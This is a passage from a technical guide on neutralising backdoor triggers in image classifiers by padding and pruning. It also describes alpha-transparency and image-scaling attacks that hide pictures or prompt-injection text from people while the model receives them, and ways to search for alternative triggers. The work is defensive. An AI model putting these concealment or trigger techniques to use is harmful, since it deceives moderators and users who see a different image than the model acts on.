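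Normalisation with a fixed mean and standard deviation can safely come after padding, as long as v is a raw value. Some systems instead normalise each picture by its own mean and standard deviation, which breaks the second condition of the proof because the user's picture then affects the frame. For example, if the standard deviation over the whole canvas is 0.2, a frame with a raw value of 0.5 becomes 1 when a dark photograph brings the mean to 0.3, and −1 when a bright one brings it to 0.7. Writing a constant into the frame after normalisation prevents this, but the deployer then has to choose a constant typical of what the network saw in training.

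The padding also has to run on the deployer's server. A web page or phone app that adds the frame before uploading offers no protection, since a user can skip the app and send a request straight to the server. A bulk-upload service or a test interface that accepts ready-made blocks of numbers can also let users bypass the padding. The simplest arrangement is to package the padding and the model together so that other software can call only g. If g accepts exactly three channels, the caller cannot supply a fourth.

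To test the arrangement, the deployer can submit the same photograph several times with different contents in the pathway and check that the blocks are identical to the last digit just before they enter the model. Comparing the model's answers is less reliable, because the same calculation can give slightly different results in different software. When Kim and colleagues ran the same model in two programs on 2,792 samples, the probabilities differed by up to 0.0000023.

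That check used stored samples from 2024 and 2025, so it couldn't have revealed the zeros in the 2026 data. A deployer's test should start with a file, as a user's request does. The service can also check the pathway just before the model runs on each request, and refuse to answer if it holds anything other than v.

### Published measurements

The guarantee for internal padding comes from the proof, not a measured attack success rate. An experiment with triggers in ordinary pixels shows what can happen without that guarantee.

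*Debiasing Backdoor Attack* (2022) presented removing data bias as a benign use for backdoors. Wu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor for Debias*, pursued the same aim with celebrity photographs that carry labels such as "attractive". An ordinary classifier trained on these labels got different shares of positive and negative cases right for men and women, with an average gap of 25.83 percentage points. The researchers planted two triggers, a red and a blue square, that pushed the answers in opposite directions. Adding the blue square to pictures of men and the red one to pictures of women reduced the gap to 2.79 points.

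The system needs each person's sex to add the right square, so Wu and colleagues trained a second model, the student. It received the pictures without squares and learned to reproduce the first model's answers to the same pictures with squares. Users can still draw a square on a photograph, so the team tested whether the student would respond to it.

| Model | No square | Blue square on every picture | Red square on every picture |
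|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 75.45 | 75.66 | 75.43 |
| Student | 78.31 | 78.25 | 74.55 |

The figures are equalised accuracy for the label "attractive", which is the average of the model's percentage accuracy on four groups (positive and negative cases among men, and the same among women). Wu and colleagues conclude that the student does not rely on the triggers. The blue square result is consistent with that, but the red square result is hard to reconcile with it, because the red square lowered the student's score by 3.76 points and the ordinary classifier's by 0.02. If the trigger had been in a fourth channel with internal padding, the user's version of it would have had no effect.

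For data in tables, such as census records, Wu and colleagues put the trigger in an extra column that only the first model reads. The student has no input for that column, so a user can't activate anything through it.

### What padding costs

Closing a pathway does little harm only if honest users have no use for it. In Sun and colleagues' model, honest users benefit from the fourth channel. Accuracy was 75.62% when the channel marked a box around the main object and 77.41% when it marked the object's exact outline. If a deployer fixed the channel at 1, accuracy would be 73.37% for everyone, a loss of about four points for users who can supply an outline.

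A fixed canvas also limits the size of pictures. Many convolutional networks can process pictures of any size, but with the canvas every picture has to become 32 × 32 first, so large photographs lose detail and wide ones lose their edges or their proportions. The deployer could instead put a frame of fixed width around a picture of any size. For a picture h pixels high and w wide, a 4-pixel frame has

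$$(h+8)(w+8) - hw = 8h + 8w + 64$$

positions, which gives 576 for a 32 × 32 picture, as before. The guarantee still holds, because the user's choice of size changes the length of the frame but not its contents. The network would need to have seen frames around pictures of different sizes in training, or its accuracy might suffer.

Some models accept a varying set of channels. *Atomizer-IO* (2026) compares them with fixed-layout models on satellite data, where clouds or a missing sensor can remove some channels. The fixed-layout models need zeros in place of the missing channels, while the flexible ones can leave them out. Training randomly removed some channels for all the models, so the fixed-layout ones had already processed such zeros, but the flexible models still tended to handle changes in the available channels better. A deployer using a flexible model could omit the trigger channel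 instead of filling it, provided that ordinary training pictures also lacked that channel. The service would still have to discard any version of the channel that a user supplied, which would lose some of the flexibility.

Padding also adds computation, because a convolutional network has to process every position on the 40 × 40 canvas, 56% more than in the picture alone. A fourth channel adds work only in the first layer. Its weights there do nothing useful after deployment, because v never changes and they add a fixed amount to each filter's sum on every request.

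## How does pruning first-layer weights cut a trigger off?

When the fourth input channel always holds the same value, the deployer can delete the first-layer weights that read it. If those weights add a nonzero amount to a filter's output, the deployer can add that amount to the filter's bias instead. The model then takes only three channels, so users can't supply a trigger through a fourth.

Pruning usually means deleting weights to make a network smaller, but some backdoor defences also use it. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), for example, removes units in the last convolutional layer that stay inactive on clean pictures. First-layer pruning involves less guesswork because the deployer chooses weights by the input channel they apply to rather than by how they behave.

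### Deleting one channel's weights

In shorter notation than before, and with the trigger channel t written separately, the sum that filter o computes at position p is

$$z_o(p) = b_o + \sum_{c \neq t}\sum_{q} W_{o,c,q}\; x_c(p+q) \;+\; \sum_{q} W_{o,t,q}\; x_t(p+q)$$

Here c runs over the other channels, q runs over the positions in the filter's window, W holds the weights, and b is the filter's constant, or bias. The documentation for *Conv2d*, the convolution layer in the machine-learning library PyTorch, gives the same formula, which adds a bias to a separate sum for each input channel.

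The trigger channel enters only through the last term. Deleting the weights W for channel t (the channel's slice) removes that term, whatever the channel holds. Keeping the weights and filling the channel with zeros also removes it. Every filter produces the same sums in both cases, so the pruned model gives the same answers as the four-channel model with a fourth channel of zeros, and has the same clean accuracy and attack success rate.

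For example, a filter that covers one pixel might have weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 for red, green and blue, a weight of 5.0 for the trigger channel, and a bias of −1. If all three colours are 0.5, they add 0.10 − 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 to the filter's sum. Most convolutional networks then apply a ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

| Trigger channel | Sum before ReLU | After ReLU |
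|---|---|---|
| Set to 1 | 0.25 + 5.0 − 1 = 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Set to 0 | 0.25 + 0 − 1 = −0.75 | 0 |
| Pruned | 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 | 0 |

If colour values run from 0 to 1, the colours can add at most 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 to this filter's sum, which leaves it at −0.4. No picture can therefore make this filter respond after pruning, though a filter with larger colour weights could still respond to a pattern in the photograph.

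The deployer can either delete the slice or overwrite it with zeros. After deletion, the layer has three input channels, and PyTorch stops with an error if it receives four. A forum thread, *InceptionV3 with two inputs*, shows the error message for a layer that expects six channels and gets three. A layer with zeroed weights still accepts four channels, but the fourth doesn't affect the output unless a user manages to write an infinite value into it. Zero times infinity is "not a number" in computer arithmetic, which could spoil the output. Deleting the slice also prevents this.

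### How much of the model goes

ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, start with 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels. With a four-channel input, that layer has 64 × 7 × 7 × 4 = 12,544 weights. Pruning the fourth channel's 3,136 weights leaves 9,408. In a base-size vision transformer with 16 × 16 pixel patches (ViT-B/16), the matrix that turns each patch into 768 numbers has 16 × 16 × 4 × 768 = 786,432 weights, and 196,608 of them belong to the fourth channel.

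Both cuts remove a quarter of the first layer's weights but very few of the whole model's. In *PadChannel*, Kim (2023) added a fourth channel to two ResNets for reasons unrelated to backdoors. The 3,136 extra weights made up 0.027% of the smaller network and 0.012% of the larger one. The slice cut from ViT-B/16 is about 0.23% of the 86 million weights that Dosovitskiy and colleagues report for the model. The fourth channel increased computation by 2.2% in Kim's smaller ResNet and 1.0% in the larger, and pruning would save about that much.

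The layers after the first don't have to change. *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026) notes that in the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in pictures, only the first layer, the patch embedding, has parameters that depend on the number of input channels.

### Folding a nonzero neutral value into the bias

If the neutral value v isn't zero, deleting the slice alone changes the model, because the fourth channel used to contribute something on clean pictures too. That contribution is easy to work out. As Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Branch Block*, point out, a filter that slides over a constant grid produces the constant times the sum of the filter's weights. The deployer deletes the slice and replaces the bias with

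$$b'_o = b_o + v\sum_q W_{o,t,q}$$

Alpha-CLIP, whose neutral setting is a fourth channel full of ones, shows why the deleted weights' contribution has to be folded into the bias. The code that Sun and colleagues published normalises this channel with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.26, so a 1 reaches the first layer as (1 − 0.5) / 0.26 = 1.92, and a 0 as −1.92. Deleting the channel's weights without changing the bias would be the same as feeding the layer a normalised zero, which is a raw value of 0.5, halfway between "foreground" and "background". The correct bias is the original plus 1.92 times the sum of the deleted weights.

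Sun and colleagues used the same algebra to add the fourth channel. They started its weights at zero, so before further training the new model ignored the channel and behaved like the original CLIP.

Some first layers have no bias to fold v·ΣW into, since PyTorch makes the bias optional. Often the next layer is batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean from each filter's output and rescales the result. The deployer can then subtract v·ΣW from that mean, which has the same effect as adding it to the filter's output. Straight after its first layer, a vision transformer adds a position embedding, a trained list of numbers that encodes where a patch sits. The deployer can add v·ΣW to the embedding of every patch.

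If the key is a constant in the fourth channel, the owner of a locked model could fold it into the weights in the same way. But then a thief who copied the file would get a working model. With internal padding, the owner can keep the key in separate code.

### Why folding goes wrong at the edges

Many convolutional layers pad the image with zeros. At the edge of the image, part of the filter's window covers this padding, where the fourth channel holds 0 instead of v, but the folded bias still adds the full amount.

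Suppose a 3 × 3 filter has nine trigger-channel weights of 0.1 each, and v = 1. In the interior, the channel contributes 0.9. Along a side, three of the nine weights fall on the zero padding, so the channel contributes 0.6. At a corner, five do, so it contributes 0.4. After folding, the filter adds 0.9 everywhere, which is 0.3 too much along the sides and 0.5 too much at the corners. On a 32 × 32 picture, this affects 124 of the 1,024 positions, or 12%. A vision transformer's patches don't overlap and need no padding if they divide the picture evenly, so folding is exact in that case.

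A network can use this difference between edge and interior. Kim's fourth channel held a 1 at every pixel, and therefore a 0 on the rim, solely so that the network could tell where the picture ended. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes, the larger ResNet's average accuracy over five training runs rose from 76.43% to 76.64% with the channel. The other three networks that Kim tried showed no statistically significant change. Kim compared networks trained with and without the channel, so the results don't measure what a trained network would lose if someone pruned it, but they suggest that the loss would often be small. The loss need not stay at the edges, though, because *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that boundary effects reach all regions of the input.

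Ding and colleagues had the same problem when merging two convolutional layers into one. One of their solutions is to pad the edges with the constant instead of zeros. In an already trained network, this would change the sums at the edges to ones the network wasn't trained with.

For a picture of fixed size, the deployer can make an exact correction by computing the fourth channel's contribution once, with the zero rim in place, and storing it as a map with one number per filter and position. For the 64-filter layer on a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, where the filter moves two pixels at a time, this map has 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816 numbers. It would replace 3,136 weights, so internal padding is the more sensible choice here.

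Another option is to train a replacement first layer to imitate the original, though this takes training data and the result is only approximate. Shulzhenko, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026) did this for merged layers in *From Deep to Shallow*, because no general formula is known for merging when the second layer pads its input. In a test case where an exact formula existed, the network with the exact merged layer reached 91.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the network with a trained replacement, which used smaller filters, reached 91.28%.

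The trainer can avoid this problem by recentring the channel before training, so that its neutral value is 0 at the first layer. In the road-sign example, normalisation turned a raw 0 into −0.33. If the trainer leaves the fourth channel out of normalisation, or subtracts the neutral value instead of the mean, the channel and the rim both hold zeros on clean pictures. The channel then contributes zero at every position, so deleting its slice does not change the output on clean pictures, and nothing has to be folded into the bias. A deployer who shifts the channel after training has to compensate in the bias, which brings back the error at the edges.

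### Why a border can't be pruned away

Because the frame and the photograph share their first-layer weights, deleting the ones that respond to a striped frame would change how the model processes every photograph. (A network whose first layer has a separate weight for every input number would be different, but modern image models rarely work that way.)

The deployer could instead leave the frame out and run the network on the photograph alone. This keeps a trigger in the frame away from the model as well as padding does, but it doesn't give the same answers, even if the neutral frame is all zeros. With the 32 × 32 photograph in the middle of the 40 × 40 canvas, the first layer's sums over the photograph are the same with or without the frame, because a rim of zeros replaces the missing frame. Over most of the frame, however, a filter with a bias of 0.3 outputs 0.3, and the second layer uses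 those values near the photograph's edge. Without the frame, the second layer uses a rim of zeros instead, so the two versions differ from that layer on. Removing the frame also leaves fewer positions to average in any layer that averages over the whole grid.

A vision transformer has no border weights to delete either, but it can run on any number of patches. If the canvas is cut into 100 patches, the deployer could drop the 36 border patches after the first layer and keep the other 64.

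Dropping patches also changes the calculation, because of attention, the step in which each patch takes a weighted average over all the patches. For patch i, the result is

$$h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, u_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where u is the information a patch contributes and s is a score for how relevant patch j is to patch i. The shares α add up to 1, and constant patches take their share like any others. If all 100 scores are equal, the 36 border patches have 36% of the weight between them. If the photograph's patches contribute 1 on average and the border patches 0, the result is 0.64 with the border and 1 without it.

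A fixed bias can't make up the difference, because the scores depend on the photograph. After the first round of attention, the border patches are no longer constant, because they have taken in information from the photograph that later layers may use.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how much filling a region instead of dropping it can affect a model's predictions. They removed 16 × 16 patches from ImageNet pictures, blacking them out for a ResNet and dropping them for a vision transformer. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly, even when the patches were unimportant, and shifted towards classes such as maze and crossword puzzle. The transformer's predictions mostly stayed the same even after large parts of the picture were removed. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports examples of the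 same contrast.

The ResNet had never seen black squares in training, and much of the problem went away when Jain and colleagues retrained it on pictures with half the patches blacked out. Their results therefore don't show that dropping a border is better than filling it. A model that always had a neutral frame in training is in a similar position to the retrained ResNet. It is used to the filled border, so the missing border is the one that needs testing.

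Some models don't even have a separate slice of first-layer weights for each channel. *Panopticon* (2025), a model for images from many kinds of satellite sensor, applies the same convolution to each channel and then combines the results with attention. Deleting the convolution's weights would therefore cut off every channel, not just the trigger channel. The deployer can instead fill the trigger channel or leave it out, but these two options will generally give different outputs, for the same reason as with patches.

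### Checking that the two models agree

Where padding and pruning are algebraically equivalent, a deployer can test the equivalence by running the original model on a photograph with v in the fourth channel and the pruned model on the same photograph with three channels. The outputs should be equal up to rounding. The deployer should compare the raw scores for all classes, since two models can pick the same class while their scores differ.

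Exact equality is too strict a requirement. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) explains that the order of additions affects the result, so two mathematically identical calculations may not agree to the last bit. Single-precision numbers hold about 7 decimal digits and double-precision ones about 16. In another forum thread, *Batch size brings small error in prediction*, a user adds the same 10,000 random numbers in two different orders and gets totals that differ by 0.000025. Graphics cards can add to the difference by using a faster, less precise number format or by choosing a different algorithm from one run to the next.

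Running both models in double precision on an ordinary processor makes the test much better at detecting a forgotten bias, because rounding differences shrink by a factor of many millions while the bias's effect stays the same size.

Comparing the first layer's outputs is a stronger test, because it can show that they match for every possible picture. A 7 × 7 filter on three channels multiplies 147 numbers by fixed weights and adds a bias, so it has 148 fixed quantities. If two such filters agree on 148 windows of random noise, they agree on all windows, apart from rounding. So 148 pictures of random noise are enough to test every position, including the corners, and they need no labels. If the first layers agree and the rest of the network is unchanged, the final outputs must agree too, provided that no part of the input bypasses the first layer. In *LAS-CLIP* (2026), for example, the user's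 mask bypasses it by entering the attention layers through an adapter, so first-layer pruning would not affect the mask.

The pattern of a mismatch helps locate the mistake. If a filter's output is off by the same amount everywhere, the deployer probably forgot to fold in the neutral value. If it is off only at the edges, the zero padding is the cause. A difference that varies with the photograph suggests the deployer deleted the wrong slice.

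The test can't rule out that the trigger has nothing to do with the fourth channel, because both models would agree in that case too. A deployer who knows the trigger can check this by putting it into the original model's fourth channel once and confirming that the behaviour appears.

### Choosing between padding and pruning

Internal padding is simpler to apply widely than pruning. It works for channels and borders, in any architecture and with any neutral value, and it doesn't change the weights. For a fourth channel with a neutral value of zero, pruning is about as simple, and it doesn't depend on a step running correctly on every request.

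Mistakes are usually easier to notice with pruning than with padding. If someone adds a new upload route and forgets the padding, the four-channel model accepts whatever arrives, and nothing looks wrong until a user sends the trigger. A model whose fourth-channel weights have been deleted produces an error if it receives a fourth channel. Most pruning mistakes also hurt ordinary users, so an accuracy test has a good chance of revealing them.

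The worst mistake is to delete the wrong slice, since software differs in whether it stores the extra channel first or last. If the deployer of the one-pixel filter deleted the red weight instead of the trigger weight, the layer would still accept three channels, but it would apply −0.1 to red, 0.4 to green and 5.0 to blue. With all colours at 0.5, the sum would be 1.65 instead of −0.75. Users could then control the input to the trigger weight through the blue in their photographs. In a service that only accepts three channels, this is worse than having no defence. The equality check catches the mistake on the first picture.

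A similar mistake is easy to make with grouped convolutions, in which each group of filters reads only some of the channels. If one group reads red and green and the other reads blue and the trigger, PyTorch stores two channels of weights per filter. The second channel holds the weights for green in half of the filters and for the trigger in the rest, so deleting it from every filter would remove green too.

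Standard tools can also do something other than what the deployer intended. PyTorch's pruning functions, described in Paganini's *Pruning Tutorial*, include several that remove the smallest weights first. They would remove colour weights of 0.2 before a trigger weight of 5.0, so the deployer has to specify the slice directly. TIAToolbox, a library for medical images, has a function called *patch_first_conv* that changes the number of input channels, either reusing the trained weights or starting from random ones. Random weights would damage the model, and retraining may not repair it fully. *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* describes an avalanche-mapping model that was given a new first layer for six channels of radar and terrain data. Even after training, it did worse than the best version with three channels.

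Padding is easy to undo, which helps if the deployer wants to switch the trigger on for a few vetted users but also means that a careless change to the settings can switch it on for everyone. Deletion can't be undone without the original file. PyTorch's pruning can be undone at first, because by default its functions only mask the weights. Paganini shows that the saved model still contains the originals under another name until the engineer calls a further function to make the pruning permanent. A deployer who passes on the file as "pruned" before then also passes on the trigger's weights.

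A properly pruned file keeps its protection when another team copies it to a new service, whereas padding is part of the old service's code and isn't copied with the file. Pruning is therefore the better default for a fourth channel with a neutral value of zero, with the original file stored where the service can't load it. For a border, or for a nonzero neutral value in a network with a zero rim, padding is the measure that matches what the model learned.

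## Can file decoding or resizing let a trigger back in?

Internal padding and first-layer pruning both require a three-channel photograph of the right size, so the service decodes, converts and resizes each uploaded file. These steps cannot put a trigger into the fourth channel, because either the service fills that channel afterwards or the model no longer has it. But they can give the model a very different picture from the one a person sees on opening the file.

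A user who is allowed to upload any photograph can put a trigger in the colour channels without hiding it. Hiding the trigger matters when a moderator or filter checks uploads first, or when an honest user uploads a file that someone else prepared.

### Decoding and colour conversion

The user chooses the file, and therefore its dimensions, number of channels and colour system. The file name is not a reliable guide to the format, because a file called photo.jpg can hold a PNG image. The three-channel requirement must therefore apply to the decoded image, which must be one frame of H × W × 3 values, in red, green, blue order and on the scale that the later steps expect.

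The service can copy a grey picture's single channel into the red, green and blue channels. Files with four channels vary. In a PNG, the fourth is alpha, which records how opaque each pixel is, but a JPEG made for printing usually stores cyan, magenta, yellow and black. Dropping the fourth channel from that JPEG would discard the black ink and leave three channels that aren't red, green and blue, so the service has to convert the colours to red, green and blue first.

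If a programmer carelessly loads a PNG as four channels and passes them straight to a four-channel model, the user's transparency values end up in the model's trigger channel, even though the PNG's alpha channel and the trigger channel are different things.

### Two pictures in one file

An image viewer shows a partly transparent pixel as a mixture of its stored colour C and the viewer's background colour B:

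$$P = \alpha\, C + (1-\alpha)\, B$$

Here α runs from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). A pixel with a stored brightness of 0.8 and an α of 0.25 has a displayed brightness of 0.2 (dark) on a black background and 0.95 (nearly white) on a white one. If the model's software discards the alpha channel, the model receives 0.8. Even a fully transparent pixel has a stored colour, which survives opening and resaving the file without changes, according to the image-forensics site FotoForensics.

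An attacker who chooses both the colours and the transparency can therefore make a file that contains one picture for people and another for the model. McKee and Noever (2024), in *Transparency Attacks*, demonstrated this on sixteen systems, including GPT-4's image input, the object detector YOLOv5 and several standard classifiers. In one example, people saw an airliner and GPT-4 described a mushroom cloud. Without an alpha layer, GPT-4 described the airliner correctly. In *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Language and Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), the same researchers hid a falling share price beneath a rising one, and GPT-4 reported the fall. These demonstrations used selected images, so they don't give a success rate.

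*AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) examined how 80 open-source and 20 commercial models treat transparency, which is stored in an image's alpha channel. Most discarded it, but Google's Bard chatbot and Cloud Vision service put a black or white background behind the picture instead. This may explain why McKee and Noever had found Bard harder to fool, although a tuned version of their attack later worked on its successor, Gemini. Xia and Chen made 6,500 attack images, and all 20 people in a viewing test identified the picture meant for human eyes. They report a success rate of 100%, but the attack assumes that the model's software discards alpha, so there is no reason to expect the same rate on systems that don't.

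The method also works on video. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined pairs of driving videos and ran five object detectors on the results. They too report 100% success, meaning the detected objects always matched the hidden video better than the visible one. The average match was 44.1% for the hidden video and 8.2% for the visible one. In a harder test, they ran Open-VCLIP, a model that matches videos with text labels, on 6,660 combined clips. The hidden clip's label came first in 71.56% of cases and among the top five in 90.68%. For the visible clip, the figures were 0.06% and 1.83%.

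File formats and viewers limit these attacks. MP4 video has no alpha channel, though WebM can have one. The disguise also depends on the viewer's background colour, which is black in most of the video players that Yi and colleagues checked and grey on YouTube. The method works only on greyscale scenes, because each pixel has a single α that changes the brightness of all three colours together.

None of these studies used a model with a backdoor, but a trigger in the colour channels should be easier to hide than a whole scene, since the rest of the photograph can stay opaque and in full colour. Discarding the alpha channel prevents a trigger from entering through it but leaves whatever the user stored in the three colour channels.

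### Blending or flagging

Noever and McKee argue that a fix would require retraining the models and changing their architecture. Yi and colleagues propose a much simpler fix, blending every frame onto a black background before the detector runs. The model then receives roughly what a viewer with a black background would show, and its weights don't change.

Any fixed background works, but white is better for honest users' logos and scanned documents because black lettering on a transparent background disappears on black. A moderator whose viewer uses a different background could still see a different image from the one the model receives, so the service should show moderators the blended copy instead of the uploaded file.

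Blending makes the photograph depend on the file's alpha channel, but the independence guarantee for internal padding still holds if x stands for the picture after blending. The user could have uploaded that same picture as an opaque file, so blending gives them no new way to influence the model, and the trigger channel still holds v.

The alternative is to flag unusual transparency. Yi and colleagues suggest checking the distribution of alpha values in each frame and flagging transparency where none belongs, such as in the middle of a traffic video. Xia and Chen check brightness instead. On a black background, blending can only darken a pixel, so the hidden picture has to be at least as bright as the visible one everywhere, and the attack keeps the two in separate brightness ranges. They report that checking for this separation caught every attack image. The check might miss a small trigger,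 which would barely change the brightness distribution of the whole picture.

A service that expects only photographs can use a stricter rule and reject any file with a pixel that isn't fully opaque, though this also rejects harmless files with soft or cut-out edges.

### How shrinking can reveal a pattern

The user also chooses the size of the upload, and the service has to shrink it to the size the model takes. Many resizing methods use only some of the original pixels. The simplest, nearest-neighbour resizing, copies one original pixel for each new one. If it shrinks a picture from 320 × 320 to 32 × 32, it copies 1,024 of the 102,400 pixels. A user can then produce the 4 × 4 white square from the German traffic signs by making just 16 of the copied pixels white, and these are too spread out for most people to notice at full size.

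Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out how exposed a method is. Let β be the scaling ratio (10 in this example) and σ the kernel width, which is how many original pixels across the method uses to compute each new pixel. For a square picture, the share of original pixels that affect the result is at most

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2$$

At a ratio of 10, that is 1% for a kernel width of 1 and 16% for a width of 4. The method is safer if the kernel grows with the ratio, so that every pixel counts. The researchers read the source code of three common libraries and found these widths:

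| Method | OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4β |
| Area averaging | β | β |

These versions date from around 2019, so deployers should check their own. Bilinear resizing was vulnerable in OpenCV but largely safe in Pillow, so the library can matter more than the resizing method.

The results of tests with 36 people matched the analysis. At ratios above 5, participants missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow. They always spotted the hidden picture with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. An attack adapted to Pillow changed fewer pixels but almost never produced the intended result.

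Area averaging, which gives every pixel in a block equal weight, doesn't stop an attacker from controlling the shrunken picture. Quiring and colleagues got the classification they wanted every time, but they had to overwrite so much of the original that the hidden picture was always visible. For example, a block of 10 × 10 pixels averages to pure white only if all 100 pixels are white, so the white-square trigger has to appear in the upload as a 40 × 40 white square.

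A deployer might want to keep a vulnerable resizing method because the model was trained with it. Quiring and colleagues offer a filter that replaces each pixel the resizing will use with the median of its neighbours. In their tests, the filter stopped every standard attack and restored the original prediction at least 99.6% of the time. It left the prediction unchanged for about 99% of unaltered pictures.

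Defences like this target hidden pictures. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) found that an attacker who targets the resizing and the model together could still exploit weaknesses in four of five such defences, including the median filter.

Prevention also leaves the deployer unaware of the attempt. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) tested ways to detect image-scaling attacks in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. They caught 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole picture. When the attack added only a small trigger, a search for regular patterns in the image's frequencies caught 90%, and a comparison of pixels caught at least 75%. An attacker who knew about the frequency search could evade it, but the pixel comparison still worked, so they recommend using both.

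### Tests on commercial systems

Later work hid written instructions instead of pictures. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), reports successful attacks on Gemini's command-line, web and programming interfaces, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI agent Genspark. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image while the model received the shrunken one. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them, and always showing users the image the model receives.

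Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much the effect depends on image size in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They hid text in 300 images of 512 × 512 pixels and tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. They counted an attack as successful if the model failed to read the text at full size but read it after the image was shrunk. The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 × 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 × 128, and 6.85% at 224 × 224. The attack is therefore a minor concern for models that take large images, but a classifier with 32 × 32 inputs shrinks almost every image drastically.

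The text in these images follows the texture of a scene, such as foliage or woven cloth, and becomes legible when shrinking smooths out the fine detail. Area averaging also smooths out detail, so it probably wouldn't help. Zhao and colleagues found that generic changes to the input gave little protection. Comparing the model's responses to an image at several sizes worked better. In a separate test, it reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any clean pictures. Against attackers who had adapted to the check once, the rate fell from 42.5% to 15.0%.

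### An order of operations

A service that combines these measures with internal padding or pruning could process each upload as follows.

1. Reject files above a size limit. The limit caps the scaling ratio, which the user would otherwise control.
2. Decode the file once, and convert it to red, green and blue according to its actual colour system. Every later check should use the decoded picture, because a second program might decode the same file differently.
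3. Blend the picture onto a fixed background and discard alpha, or reject files with transparency. This has to come before resizing. Suppose a transparent pixel with a stored brightness of 1 sits next to an opaque black one. Blended onto black first, both are 0 and so is their average. If the service averages colour and alpha separately, it gets a brightness of 0.5 and an α of 0.5, which blend to 0.25, so some of the hidden colour leaks into the picture.
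4. Resize with area averaging, or with another method whose kernel grows with the ratio. The deployer should measure clean accuracy again after changing the method, since averaging can blur details that the model relies on.
5. Give this resized copy to moderators and filters, so that they judge the picture the model will receive.
6. Normalise with a fixed mean and standard deviation, so that the user's picture can't influence the scale.
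7. Write v, in normalised units, into the fourth channel or border and run the model. A pruned model takes the three channels as they are. Padding comes last because earlier padding can let the user's pixels into the border. If the service shrank a padded canvas from 400 × 400 to 40 × 40 with Pillow's bilinear method, an eighth of the value of each frame pixel beside the photograph, away from the corners, would come from the photograph. Saving the padded canvas as a JPEG would also mix the two, because JPEG compresses blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and the frame is only 4 pixels wide.

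## Which triggers still work through the pixels users control?

Internal padding and first-layer pruning limit a user to inputs of the form (x, v), where x is the photograph and v is the neutral value of the closed channel or border. The user can no longer put the training trigger into that pathway, but still chooses every pixel of x. Suppose T is some way of editing photographs and t is the target answer. The user succeeds if

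$$\Pr\,[f(T(x), v) = t]$$

is high for photographs that don't belong to class t. The proof for internal padding puts no limit on this probability. An edit that differs from the training trigger but activates the same backdoor is an alternative trigger.

### How different patterns can produce the same features

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer turns those features into a score for each class. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, uses 512 features, so each picture becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. A 32 × 32 pixel colour picture has 3,072 numbers, so very different pictures can end up at nearly the same point.

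Training on triggered pictures makes the network map them into a region of feature space that the last layer classifies as t. Because the last layer receives features rather than pixels, any other pattern that moves a picture's features into that region also gets the label t.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured this movement. They averaged the features of many pictures with the trigger and without it, and took the direction from one average to the other:

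$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trigger}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trigger}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

They then shifted the features of 100 clean pictures along d without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance that the real trigger moves the features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. An alternative trigger can therefore work even if it imitates the real one rather poorly.

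### Searching for alternative triggers

The idea is older than the 2026 study. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, made new triggers without knowing the original one or having the training data. They put a noise-removing network in front of the classifier and searched for changes to a picture that altered the classifier's output. The added network made these changes appear as visible patches of colour. A person then cropped one of the patches, or copied its colour, and pasted it onto other pictures as a 30 × 30 square. On a five-class model, the best square succeeded 89.20% of the time, compared with 72.60% for the original trigger and 11.02% for random crops.

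*Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an automatic search that started from 50 different points for each model. The search found several clusters of effective patches, and only some of the patches resembled the original trigger.

Abad and colleagues tested the idea more widely, on three datasets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) and two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and VGG-19). They used four kinds of trigger: a white 3 × 3 square in the corner, a faint cartoon cat blended over the whole image, a slight warping of the image, and a pattern generated separately for each image.

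Their search edits a clean picture in small steps to increase

$$J(x) = \log P_t(x) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x),\, d\rangle$$

where P_t is the model's probability for the target class, φ(x) is the picture's features, and β sets how strongly the search favours movement along d. In the main experiment, no colour value could change by more than 32/255, or about 13% of the full range. The resulting patterns put between 63.44% and 100% of pictures into the target class, depending on the model. The rate was above 89% for 21 of the 24 models, and the other three all had the trigger that varies from picture to picture.

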